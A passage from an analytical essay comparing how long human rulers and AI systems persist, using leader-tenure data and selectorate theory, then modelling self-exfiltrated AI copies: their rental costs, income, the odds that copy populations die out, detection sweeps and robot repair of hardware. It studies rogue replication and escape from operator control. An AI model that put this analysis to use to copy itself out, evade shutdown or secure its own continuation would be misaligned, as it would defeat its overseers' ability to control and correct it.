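| Regular exit | 1,955 | 68.5% | 15.5% |
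| Irregular removal | 577 | 20.2% | 4.6% |
| Natural death | 184 | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Retirement through ill health | 60 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide or unknown | 8 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| All exits | 2,856 | 100% | 22.6% |

A failure rate of 22.6% a year means one exit for every 4.4 years in office. Natural death and ill health account for about 2 percentage points of that rate. If leaders had never died naturally or fallen ill but had faced the same politics, the average time between exits would have risen by about five months, from 4.4 years to 4.8.

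This calculation assumes that the risks are constant and independent, but they are neither. At a constant risk of 22.6% a year, the median leader would last about three years, but the actual median is two, so the risk must be higher at the start and lower for leaders who survive that period.

Newer versions of the data cover more years but show a similar pattern. The dataset's home page, *Archigos*, lists a version that runs to the end of 2015. A software copy of that version has 3,409 records, according to its documentation, peacesciencer's *Archigos*. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, extended the data by another year and found that 71% of leaders left office regularly, 15% left irregularly, 2% were removed by foreign powers and 7% died in office.

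Most of the drop in irregular removals, from about 20% to 15%, can't be real. Fifteen percent of 3,409 records is about 510, but Archigos had already counted 577 irregular removals by 2004. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith must have left some of those leaders out of their sample or classified them differently. Smith's *National Political Leaders and Causes of Death* has since updated the entry and exit dates to January 2022. *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate dataset that goes back to 1789 and gives assassinations their own code, which should make it easier to separate them from coups.

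Losing office is much more dangerous for leaders who are removed irregularly than for those who leave regularly. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) looked at leaders who lost power between 1919 and 2003 and what happened to them in the following year. Only 8% of those who left regularly were exiled, imprisoned or killed. Among those removed irregularly, 80% were: 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% were killed.

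Goemans argues that leaders who expect this kind of treatment have a reason to take large risks to stay in power, including starting wars. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models partly follows the same reasoning.

### Old age and assassination

The chance of dying within a year at a given age follows from a table of life expectancies. If *e* is the average number of years a person has left at that age, and *f* is the average number left a year later, the chance is roughly (1 + *f* − *e*) / (*f* + 0.5). The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which uses US figures for 2021, lists 20.41 remaining years for a man of 60 and 19.70 for a man of 61. The 60-year-old's chance of dying within the year was therefore 0.29/20.2, or about 1.4%.

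| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 70 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 80 | about 6% | about 4.5% |

The figures for age 80 continue the trend between 70 and 76. All of them are somewhat high for today because 2021 was a pandemic year. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, male life expectancy at birth was 75.8 years, up from 73.5 in 2021.

Leaders also generally have better medical care than the public, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compare their ages with Swedish life expectancy. Death rates among pensioners may be a closer guide, since people with pensions tend to live longer. In an example in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a man who draws a pension and is 70 in 2026 has a 1.6% chance of dying that year.

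But holding office may shorten life. Medical Xpress' *Election risk* (2015) describes a study led by Harvard Medical School that compared elected heads of government with the runners-up. The winners lived 2.7 fewer years after adjustment for age, and their risk of death was 23% higher. Runners-up are a much better comparison than the general public because they were also healthy and ambitious enough to run for the highest office. Still, a 23% increase would raise a yearly risk of 1.4% only to 1.7%.

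Assassination is rarer than natural death. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) counted 298 attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004, of which 59 succeeded. About a quarter of the serious attempts, in which the attacker used the weapon, were fatal. A leader's yearly risk of assassination was near 1% in the 1910s and fell below 0.3% by the end of the period.

Forethought lists protection from assassination as one advantage of an AI with many copies. For an average modern ruler, that protection would lower the yearly chance of leaving office, about 23%, by less than 0.3 percentage points. But the risk of assassination is low partly because of bodyguards, armored cars and closed roads, so it is weak evidence of how long an unprotected ruler would live.

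Aging matters far more to rulers who are hard to remove. In the monarchies covered by Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set*, about 5% of rulers lost power each year, not counting natural deaths. An 80-year-old king with the usual 6% annual risk of death for his age is therefore slightly more likely to die in a given year than to be overthrown. At a combined rate of 11%, he would have about nine years left on the throne on average, and fewer once his rising risk of death is included. If he did not age or die naturally, he would have 20. The claim that not aging is a great advantage for an AI is therefore much stronger for one whose power is already secure than for one that could lose its position next year.

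### The people a ruler depends on

A ruler needs soldiers for protection, officials to carry out orders and money to pay both. The people who provide these are also the most likely to remove the ruler from power.

Archigos records 501 irregular removals of leaders after 1918, of which the military or other members of the government carried out 334, or two-thirds. Rebels were responsible for 54 and popular protest for 31. Attackers acting alone killed 24 leaders. Most of these rulers were removed by people who already controlled the guards, the barracks or the ministries. An AI's operator is in a similar position, because it already has the access it needs to switch the machines off.

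Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use selectorate theory to explain why rulers depend on their supporters. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in who leads, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs. A dictator with a small coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards such as money, contracts and jobs, but a democratic leader needs too many people for that and has to rely more on policies that benefit everyone.

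Supporters also care about future rewards. Suppose a dictator depends on 100 supporters drawn from 10,000 eligible people. A supporter who helps a rival take power has only a 1 in 100 chance of a place in the rival's permanent coalition, because the rival can choose from all 10,000. Staying loyal is much safer if the dictator is healthy, firmly established and likely to keep the same supporters.

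The calculation changes when the dictator is ill. Let *h* be the dictator's chance of surviving the next period, and let *W/S* be the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, here 0.01. A loyal supporter keeps their place with probability *h* + (1 − *h*) × *W/S*, because a successor might also include them. A defector gets a place with probability *W/S*, so loyalty improves a supporter's chances by *h* × (1 − *W/S*). This advantage is 99 percentage points if the dictator is healthy, 49.5 if the dictator has an even chance of dying, and zero if death is certain.

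To test this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked up how former leaders had died. Of the 1,048 who died in office or within ten years of leaving it, 446 had a chronic illness, such as cancer, that people close to them would probably have noticed. In the year a leader died of such an illness, their risk of being removed by domestic opponents was nearly four times that of a healthy leader. For other natural deaths, which supporters were less likely to see coming, the risk was about two and a half times that of a healthy leader. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but both estimates are too uncertain to establish it.

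Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that economic growth was about two percentage points higher in the year a leader died of a chronic illness. This fits their prediction that sick leaders have to offer supporters more. It counts against the simpler explanation that sick leaders lose power because they govern badly, which should make their economies do worse. But they know only when and how a leader died, not what supporters knew at the time. Losing power may also damage a leader's health, which would produce some of the same link between the two.

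The rulers of Iran in 1979 and the Philippines in 1986 were both chronically ill when mass protests broke out. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that supporters might have been willing to suppress the protests if they had expected years of further rewards, but that they had little reason to do such dangerous work for a dying ruler.

If this theory is right, the earlier estimate of five extra months is too low, because an immortal ruler would avoid both death and the disloyalty that comes before it. An AI in power could have this advantage if its supporters believed it would last. A published retirement date might encourage disloyalty, much like news that a king has a year to live.

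Income from natural resources can make a ruler less dependent on taxpayers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that a leader's risk of removal is about 17% lower when this income is higher by an amount equal to 10% of the economy. Similarly, a data center with its own solar panels depends less on the grid. But people still have to maintain the oil wells and the solar panels, and the ruler still needs guards.

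A dictator's risk of losing power also changes with time in office. Leaders with small coalitions are the most likely to fall in their first year, before they have replaced the people they don't trust, but also the most likely to still be in power after ten years. In democracies, the risk stays fairly constant. Claude models show almost the opposite pattern to dictators, as they are fairly safe in their first year but not in their second.

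### Regimes that outlast their leaders

After assassins killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Geddes and colleagues use this case to distinguish the fall of a dictator from the fall of a dictatorship. They define a regime by its basic rules, written or not, about which group can supply its leaders and who influences its choices.

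One dataset covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. On average, a leader lasted about seven years before being ousted, and a regime lasted about twice as long. The regime survived the leader's fall about half the time. When it did not, another dictatorship followed more often than a democracy.

A regime outlasts its leader by more when something besides the leader can sustain it. In monarchies, where a royal family can supply the next ruler, about 2% of regimes ended each year, compared with 5% of rulers' tenures. In military regimes, the rates were about 13% and 16–20%. In personalist dictatorships, where one person controls policy and appointments, the two rates were nearly the same.

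How a leader leaves office probably matters as well. *When Dictators Die* found that regimes usually survive a leader's natural death in office, while the 50% figure from Geddes and colleagues comes mostly from leaders who were forced out. A rival strong enough to remove a dictator may also be strong enough to replace everyone around them. Jones and Olken found that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to lasting moves toward democracy, compared with failed attempts. Because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, this is fairly good evidence that the death itself caused the change.

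For an AI, the closest thing to a regime is a model family whose members replace one another under the same operator. The comparison shows that an institution can last even when each leader's tenure is short, but it doesn't show that the institution's goals will last. Goemans and colleagues point out that many leaders who had practiced central economic planning later introduced market reforms when it suited them. A model family's values could likewise change while its name stayed the same.

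### Comparing like with like

The table below compares each part of a human ruler's persistence with the closest part of an AI's. The AI figures come from the hardware logs and retirement dates discussed earlier.

| What lasts | Human leader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Body or hardware | Men's yearly chance of death: 1.4% at 60, about 6% at 80 (estimated) | GPUs replaced on the Delta supercomputer: 0.4–0.8% a year (measured) |
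| Body or hardware in old age | Rises steeply after 60 (measured) | AI chips after 15 years of heavy use (unknown) |
| Survival of deliberate attack | Yearly risk of assassination: below 0.3% (measured) | Yearly risk that an attack destroys a site (unknown) |
| Tenure or time in service | Median of 24 months (measured) | Median of 14 months for Claude, 21–23 for OpenAI's models (estimated) |
| Institution or line of successors | Autocratic regimes: about 14 years on average (measured) | Life of a model family (unknown) |
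| Movement or stored weights | Typical life of a political or religious movement (unknown) | Typical life of a model's weights (unknown) |

The two figures in the tenure row measure different things, so they don't show that AI models and presidents are about equally secure. Retiring a model is more like replacing old equipment than overthrowing a leader. No AI has held power comparable to a head of government's, so there is no record of how long one would keep it. An AI that had loyal supporters or controlled its own machines might last far longer than 14 months.

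Archigos also leaves out everyone who tried to take power and failed, and the retirement dates leave out models that were never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Including them would considerably shorten the typical time in power or in service.

A human body has some practical advantages over a data center. Unlike a server, a president can work without electricity. Cuts heal and most infections clear up without a technician or spare parts, although the body repairs itself less effectively with age. People can also survive for days without water and weeks without food, which is longer than most sites can run on stored fuel.

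The law protects people more than it protects models. Killing a president is a crime nearly everywhere, even for those with the power to do it, and the prospect of prison deters some of them, whereas a company can generally delete its own model without breaking any law.

An AI has an advantage over human rulers because an operator can restore it from a stored copy, while no one can restore a ruler's brain to its state before a severe stroke. The operator can store the AI for ten years and restart it with its weights unchanged, or load it at another site after a fire.

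Pausing and copying an AI protect its weights better than its position. While it is switched off, someone else has to do its work and may keep the job. A copy restored after a coup would have its old abilities, but not necessarily its passwords, its budget or anyone willing to follow its instructions. It would be much like the 41% of forcibly removed leaders who went into exile, except that it could wait longer for a chance to return.

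## Tests and models: AI copies outside their operator's control

Self-exfiltration is when an AI copies its own weights to computers its operator does not control. The operator could then shut down everything it runs itself, but the model would survive elsewhere. Nobody can switch off every copy of a model with public weights either.

An AI copy outside its operator's control would still need chips, electricity, a network connection and money, and it would have to get them from people with no obligation to it. It would also lose most of the advantages it had under its operator, including its customers and its budget. If it ran on a rented server, the server's owner could close the account for non-payment without learning that the customer was an AI.

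Escape would still greatly extend how long the weights alone could persist, because a terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary disk and could sit there unnoticed for years. Keeping copies running is much harder.

In 2025, *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, found that leading models could do many but not all of the tasks that replication requires. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, found that several models could complete the whole process in tests without human help. Researchers chose the targets for both, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lacked the defenses of a real company's servers. Success in such a test doesn't show how long a copy would survive.

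### What one copy costs to run

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of chip memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes and its successor, the H200, has 141, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026). A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which is too little for the model. A server with eight H200s has 1,128, which leaves 128 gigabytes for working memory, but a single very long conversation can need more than twice that. The H200 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight American homes use on average.

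Renting eight chips for a month of 730 hours means paying for 5,840 chip-hours. The price of an H200 varies a lot:

- Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives one rental company's list price in October as $3.62 an hour, or about $21,000 a month for eight.
- 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report, gives a September market price of $4.56, or about $27,000 a month.
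- EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $6.88 for late November, or about $40,000 a month.

These sources measure prices differently, which probably explains part of the spread. The market also changes quickly. The November figure had risen 14.7% in a week, yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips. A reasonable range is $20,000 to $40,000 a month, though it could be out of date by spring.

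A copy in hiding might well pay more than an ordinary customer to rent GPUs. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that H100s cost $2.74 an hour in completed rentals in October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different samples, but the figure for completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, which a hidden copy would be poorly placed to negotiate.

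Electricity is a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the server uses about $730 worth a month. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that the server costs $320,000 to $420,000 to buy. That is 8 to 20 months' rent, and afterward the owner pays only for power, space and repairs. An AI with one rich supporter who bought and housed a server could therefore keep running far more cheaply than one that rents, but its survival would depend on that supporter.

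Smaller models cost much less to run. Air and colleagues ran one with 27 billion parameters on a single A100 and one with 122 billion on two H100s. The table uses the October list price for the A100 and the late-November price for the H100s. Its third row assumes the trillion-parameter model has been compressed to half a byte per parameter, which usually makes it less accurate.

| Model | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
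|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | One A100 | $1.35 | $1,000 |
| 122 billion parameters | Two H100s | $5.90 | $4,300 |
| 1 trillion, compressed to half a byte | Eight H100s | $23.60 | $17,000 |
| 1 trillion, one byte | Eight H200s | $29–55 | $21,000–40,000 |

The rent for one large copy would pay for 20 to 40 of the smallest. Air and colleagues add that the smallest model can fit on a consumer graphics card, so it could also run on a gaming computer. But small models are generally less capable than large ones of the same generation, and an AI outside its operator's control needs to be capable to earn money and avoid mistakes. Anyone else can run a small public model just as cheaply, so few people would pay much for its work.

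By comparison, a deposed ruler in hiding needs about 100 watts' worth of food, a hundredth of what the large server draws.

### Where the money would come from

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, reduces the question to whether an AI can continuously earn more than the rent on its chips. An AI that does can pay for a second copy, and the two can pay for more. Segerie's example was a GPU that rents for $1 an hour. For the trillion-parameter model on eight H200s, the rent is $29 to $55 an hour.

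One server can work on many tasks at once, which makes this easier to achieve. If it handled 20 tasks, less than $3 an hour from each would be enough, and many freelance jobs pay far more.

Earning any money has nevertheless proved difficult. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. Few human businesses turn a profit in four days, and newer models have come out since, so the result is weak evidence of what an AI could earn in a year. But at the November price, $5,000 would rent the eight H200s for less than four days, so a copy starting with that sum would have little time to find an income.

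A commenter on Segerie's post argued that even a competent AI would struggle to cover its costs. Companies can run AI agents legally, and they will rent more chips as long as it is profitable. That pushes the price of AI services down, or the price of chips up, until the two are about equal. Suppose a company pays $55 an hour for a server and sells its work for $58. An escaped copy selling the same work would pay the same rent, plus the costs of hiding and replacing lost accounts. If those extra costs came to more than $3 an hour, it would lose money.

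This argument seems right for a copy that does honest work and rents its hardware at market prices. It doesn't apply to a copy that steals computing time, runs on a supporter's machine or does illegal work that legitimate companies refuse. But crime attracts the police, supporters lose interest, and the owner of a hijacked server has a reason to investigate because they are paying for chips that someone else is using. Air and colleagues also note that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, which limits how much computing time a copy could steal.

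An escaped model would also become less competitive as newer models were released. The median Claude model lasted 14 months before Anthropic gave its chips to newer ones. A copy outside the company would compete with those newer models for the same customers and chips, and it would have no operator to improve it. It could switch to a better public model, but the original model would then no longer be running.

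### Growth and extinction

Whether a population of copies lasts depends on the rate *b* at which each running copy starts new ones and the rate *d* at which each stops running, because its money runs out, a provider closes its account or the police take the server. Suppose a copy earns 30% more than its own rent, and a new copy needs a month's rent in advance. The copy can then start a new one every 3.3 months on average, so *b* is 0.3 per month. Suppose also that *d* is 0.2 per month, so copies last five months on average. Both rates are invented, because nobody has observed such a population.

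Let *q* be the probability that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen is either the end of that copy, with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), or the founding of a second, with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*). In the second case, both copies' lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². This gives

*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*)

The equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*b*. The probability of extinction is the smaller of the two, so it is *d*/*b* if *b* is larger than *d*, and 1 otherwise.

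With these rates, the line has a 67% chance (0.2/0.3) of dying out, even though the average population grows by about 10% a month. Early on, when a line has only one or two copies, it can lose them all within a few weeks. About 58% of lines would die out within a year. A line that survived the year would have an 80% chance of lasting indefinitely, because it would usually have several copies by then.

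If the starts are independent, having several quickly improves the odds that at least one line survives. When each line has a 0.67 probability of dying out, the probability that all five die out is 0.67 to the fifth power, or 13%. With twelve starts, it is below 1%.

This calculation fails if one method can detect every copy, which is possible because copies of one model probably behave alike. Suppose there is a 30% chance that investigators develop such a method early and remove every copy. The probability that all five lines die out is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.13, or 39%, and extra starts cannot bring it below 30%.

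If there is a 2% chance each month of a sweep that removes every copy, even a large population has only about a 30% chance of lasting five years. Regular partial sweeps could also keep the population from growing. At 10% growth a month, it takes about 23 months to grow tenfold, so removing 90% of the copies every 23 months would be enough.

Limiting new copies is a much slower remedy. If providers checked their customers so carefully that *b* fell to 0.15 while *d* stayed at 0.2, a population of 1,000 would be certain to die out, but only after about ten years on average. That would give the copies time to find a way around the checks.

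The little evidence available suggests that *d* could be far higher than 0.2. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If a copy on a stolen server lasted only until someone detected it, and the risk of detection were constant, *d* would be about 2 per month. Each copy would have to start another every two weeks to keep the number of copies level. A program that keeps eight expensive chips busy is also probably easier to notice than an ordinary intruder. But a copy that pays for its server and causes no trouble might last for years, because the provider has no reason to investigate.

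Hardware failure matters less here. The IBM figure of 2–5% of servers failing each month would add at most 0.05 to *d*, and the provider's technicians repair rented servers. The copy would still depend on technicians, as it did under its operator.

### Staying alive and keeping up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analyzed this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and found no decisive barrier to large populations of such copies. Segerie goes further, arguing that a model able to earn enough to cover its costs, adapt and hide would be practically impossible to eradicate, because it could spread again if it survived in just one place. Shutting down the internet to stop it would disrupt food supplies to cities.

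The opposing view is that governments and chip owners would deny such copies access to most of the world's chips. A critic who replied to Segerie argued that the copies would have to constantly evade attempts to find them while improving as fast as the leading AI companies with far less compute. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool law enforcement. The critic thought superintelligent systems could manage all this, but that the danger from AI of roughly human ability was overrated compared with the danger from models people deploy deliberately.

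The cost figures support the critic's point about scale. A thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model, each on its own server, would cost $21–40 million a month and draw 10 megawatts. Together, the servers would have about 1% of the computing power of Colossus 2, one company's site. Copies with so few chips could do a lot of damage, but they could hardly train a successor that keeps up with the leading models.

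Much larger populations are less plausible. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, describes about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and a million by early 2027. Nobody has reported anything close to that. If each of the 100,000 were a large model with its own server, they would need 1,000 megawatts and $2–4 billion a month. If 20 shared each server, or if most were small models, the monthly cost would fall to $200 million or less, which is conceivable for organized crime. Even in the scenario, the rogue AIs lack the compute to improve themselves much, and copies of a newer, stolen model soon replace most of them, though the population as a whole survives.

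Other replies to Segerie challenged the assumption that escaped copies must fall behind. If the copies were very good at hacking, they might steal chips on a large scale or steal the companies' newest models. They might also catch up if the companies agreed to slow down, since the copies would not be bound by the agreement. A slowdown is the more worrying possibility, because it is most likely when people already consider AI dangerous. It would have to last a long time, though, for a group with 1% of one site's computing power to catch up.

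METR and the critic are answering somewhat different questions. A few copies need only a few servers, and there are so many chips in so many countries that finding every copy could be very difficult. Holding power takes far more, because the AI has to compete with companies and governments that have newer models and thousands of times as many chips. An escaped AI could therefore plausibly survive in hiding for years without regaining anything close to its former position.

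In May 2026, METR concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could not yet make an unauthorized deployment robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down, but expected this to change as capabilities advanced (*Progress Report*, 2026). That finding applies to machines the companies own, where they can search every log and cut the power. Nobody has run the equivalent test on copies scattered across other people's servers, where searchers would first have to identify which machines to check.

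## Trials: machines that run unattended and robots that could repair them

No matter who controls the machines an AI runs on, technicians have to replace broken parts. An AI could need fewer technicians if its hardware lasted longer without repair or if robots did the repairs. Companies and space agencies have tried both, and so far have had more success with durable hardware than with repair robots.

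### Two years on the seabed

In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed steel tube full of servers to the seafloor off Scotland's Orkney Islands as part of a research effort called Project Natick. Nobody opened the tube until a crew brought it up in July 2020.

In the tube, 6 of the 855 servers failed in just over 25 months, compared with 8 of 135 in an ordinary data center on land, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*. (Microsoft counts 864 servers in the tube.) The annual failure rate was about 0.3% under water and 2.8% on land. If the true rates were the same, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 6,000 trials.

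Microsoft suspected two main causes. The tube contained dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and no people were inside to bump into components while replacing others. Steady temperatures may also have helped. Because the trial changed all three conditions at once, we can't tell how much each one mattered. But if people were an important cause, technicians create some of the failures they repair, and estimates based on ordinary failure logs would overstate how much a site loses by doing without them.

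Nobody repaired the servers that failed during Microsoft's two-year Natick trial. Microsoft's idea was to leave failed servers switched off and replace the whole set about every five years. At Natick's failure rate, more than 98% would still be working by then. The trial is a poor guide to longer periods, because two years is too short for most parts to wear out. An AI server with eight GPUs also uses many times as much power as a typical server from 2018, and the extra heat probably shortens its life.

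Natick also used only one tube. If the tube had a one-in-three chance each year of leaking or losing its cable, it would still have had a 44% chance of lasting two years. The trial is therefore good evidence about individual servers but weak evidence about accidents that would stop them all at once. It also depended on people throughout, since the electricity came from the Orkney grid and a team on land monitored the servers.

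Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, the head of the company's cloud operations, told Data Center Dynamics that the project had worked but that she was not building undersea data centers anywhere. The reason may be commercial, since a company that wants to install newer chips every few years gains little from a data center it can access only with a barge and in calm seas.

### Forty-nine years without a repair visit

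NASA's two Voyager probes have run for decades without anyone touching them. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 on a planned five-year journey (Michigan Public, *The Little Probe That Could*, 2026). NASA now expects it to keep working until at least 2027 (Howell, *What's next for NASA interstellar Voyager 1 probe after passing 1 light-day*, 2026).

The probes carry spare parts and can switch to some of them on their own. In October 2026, NASA lost Voyager 1's signal. It came back 48 hours after the first missed contact, before engineers had sent any commands to fix the problem. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on. The probe's computers make this switch automatically when they detect a fault, then pause normal operations so that engineers can find the cause.

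Voyager has no repair staff but still needs human direction. A command takes 24 hours to reach Voyager 1, and the reply takes another 24. In September 2026, engineers used commands to switch from three devices to others that use less power. They had to switch all three at once because the devices also help keep the probe warm. Without the change, they would have had to turn off another science instrument as early as summer 2027.

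Power limits the probes most. Their generators run on the heat of decaying plutonium and lose about 4 watts a year, or roughly 200 watts since launch. JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026) describes how engineers shut down a particle detector in April 2026 after almost 49 years of nearly continuous use. Scientists and engineers had agreed years earlier on the order in which to turn off equipment.

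The Voyager probes show that electronics can last half a century without physical repair, at least when the builders plan for it and the machine does little work. Keeping an AI server running that long would be much harder. Each probe's generators produced less than 500 watts when new, about a twentieth of what a server with eight GPUs needs. Circuits from the 1970s are also far larger than those on a modern AI chip, which probably makes them hardier.

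### Computing in orbit

An AI data center in orbit would use as much power as one on the ground and be almost as hard to reach as a space probe. Early trials have been small. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with a single H100 GPU in November 2025. Larger stations exist only as designs. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) models one of these, a one-megawatt station, in detail.

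The station has 200 removable computing cartridges of 5 kilowatts each, and Turyshev assumes 12% of them fail each year. If nobody replaced them, half would have failed in less than six years. With the other parts included, the station needs about 70 repairs a year. It also needs 323 to 349 planned replacements a year, mostly to keep the equipment up to date. These figures follow from assumed failure rates, not measurements in orbit.

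Spare capacity can make up for slow repairs. In one of Turyshev's examples, the station loses a tenth of its computing power once every five years, and a replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth. This reduces its average capacity by about 1%. If a spare unit is already in orbit and can start within a day, the loss falls to less than 0.01%, but someone still has to send up another spare.

Turyshev estimates that the station would need about 6.6 tonnes of deliveries a year. At that rate, the deliveries would outweigh the 61-tonne station in a little over nine years. An AI that only needed to keep running could skip many of the planned upgrades, but it would still need the repairs.

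Robots would have to do this work. The robot Dextre has replaced batteries and cameras outside the International Space Station, but people on the ground controlled it. Turyshev notes that no mission has shown robots swapping cartridges on their own hundreds of times a year, or repairing another broken robot.

### What robots do in data centers now

Robots in working data centers mostly patrol, take sensor readings and help people inspect equipment remotely, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports high demand from AI companies for four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which can find their own way around a site and raise an alarm about intruders. None of these tasks involves replacing broken parts.

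Meta has gone further. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) relays what current and former Meta workers told WIRED about the company's trials:

| Task | Stage | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Moving server racks and tracking inventory | In use at several sites | Inventory robots struggle with corners and cables, and can't tell a red light from a green one |
| Swapping network cables | On trial in Iowa since June 2025 | Slower than technicians, and people supervise |
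| Cutting and restoring a server's power | On trial | – |
| Reseating components | On trial in Ohio | – |

One worker thought a robot able to swap cables reliably could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs. But Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines an AI company most needs to keep running. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

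Other large operators are working on similar tasks. Google showed robots handling hard drives in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* aims for "self-maintaining datacenters" and describes robots that clean optical fibers and handle the small plug-in units that connect them. Neither source gives a success rate.

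The most relevant published success rate comes from a laboratory. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot arm could unplug a fiber cable from a board built to imitate a rack of network switches, clean the cable's connector on a pad and plug it back in. The robot learned from about 100 human demonstrations of each phase, and each version of its control program had 48 attempts.

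The best version scored 76%, which He and colleagues calculated by adding the number of successful grasps to the number of successful insertions and dividing by 96. All but the weakest version grasped the connector in 88–98% of attempts, so the best one must have cleaned the cable and put it back in only about 54–65% of attempts.

The conditions were also easier than in a real rack. Every other port was empty, because the two-fingered gripper could not work cleanly among tightly packed cables. The robot failed when someone removed a red block that had been in the background during training, and again when the cable along its own arm hung differently. The researchers worked around both problems by cropping the camera images and adding pulleys that return the arm's cable to the same position, but a working data center changes in many other ways.

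Longer tests in ordinary buildings are rarer. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a wheeled robot that carried items and messages through an elderly-care facility and a university office building, opening doors and riding elevators. The robot completed 88.6% of 79 trips at one site and 80% of 40 at the other. At the higher rate, robots doing 50 repairs a day in a data center, about the number of tickets on the AI platform discussed earlier, would fail at roughly six of them.

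### Ten steps at 96%

A repair has many steps, and a failure at any of them can spoil it. Turyshev's procedure for replacing a cartridge has ten. The system checks the spare, moves the AI's work elsewhere, cuts the power and coolant, and grips the old cartridge. The robot then pulls it out, inspects the empty bay and inserts the new one. Finally, the system tests the connections, loads trusted software and gradually returns the cartridge to service.

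Suppose a repair has ten steps and each succeeds 96% of the time, independently of the others. The 96% is an invented figure. The chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%, so at 50 repairs a day, about 17 would fail.

If the robot notices each failure and can retry the step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. The chance of completing the repair rises to 0.9984 to the tenth power, or 98.4%, and fewer than one repair a day fails.

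This assumes that every failure is harmless and that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If a quarter of failures break something or go unnoticed, 1% of attempts end the repair for good. Even with unlimited retries, each step then succeeds only about 99% of the time (0.96/(0.96 + 0.01)).

| After a failed step | All ten steps succeed | Failed repairs per day, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
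| No retry | 66% | 17 |
| One retry, all failures harmless | 98.4% | 0.8 |
| Two retries, all failures harmless | 99.9% | 0.03 |
| Unlimited retries, but a quarter of failures are final | 90% | 5 |

Retries help so much that designers should worry less about how often a robot fails than about what state a failure leaves the machine in. Turyshev therefore wants every failed step to leave the cartridge firmly held and electrically safe. But retries would not have helped He and colleagues' robot when the red block was missing, because the block would still have been missing on the next attempt.

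In trials, robots that correct their own mistakes succeed more often, but the benefit is smaller than this arithmetic might suggest. *Recova* (2026) uses one AI model to watch for failures and a separate program to recover from them. On a benchmark of picking up, moving, opening and closing things, it succeeded 64.9% of the time on average, 26.9 percentage points more than the strongest alternative. It succeeded 40.5% of the time at picking something up and placing it elsewhere, the task closest to swapping a part.

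A large site would need far better results. Turyshev suggests that at most 1 in 1,000 operations should still need outside help after the robots have retried, changed tools and called on another robot. Without retries, a ten-step repair would meet that standard only if each step succeeded 99.99% of the time. With one retry per step, 99% would be enough if all failures were harmless.

### Who repairs the robots

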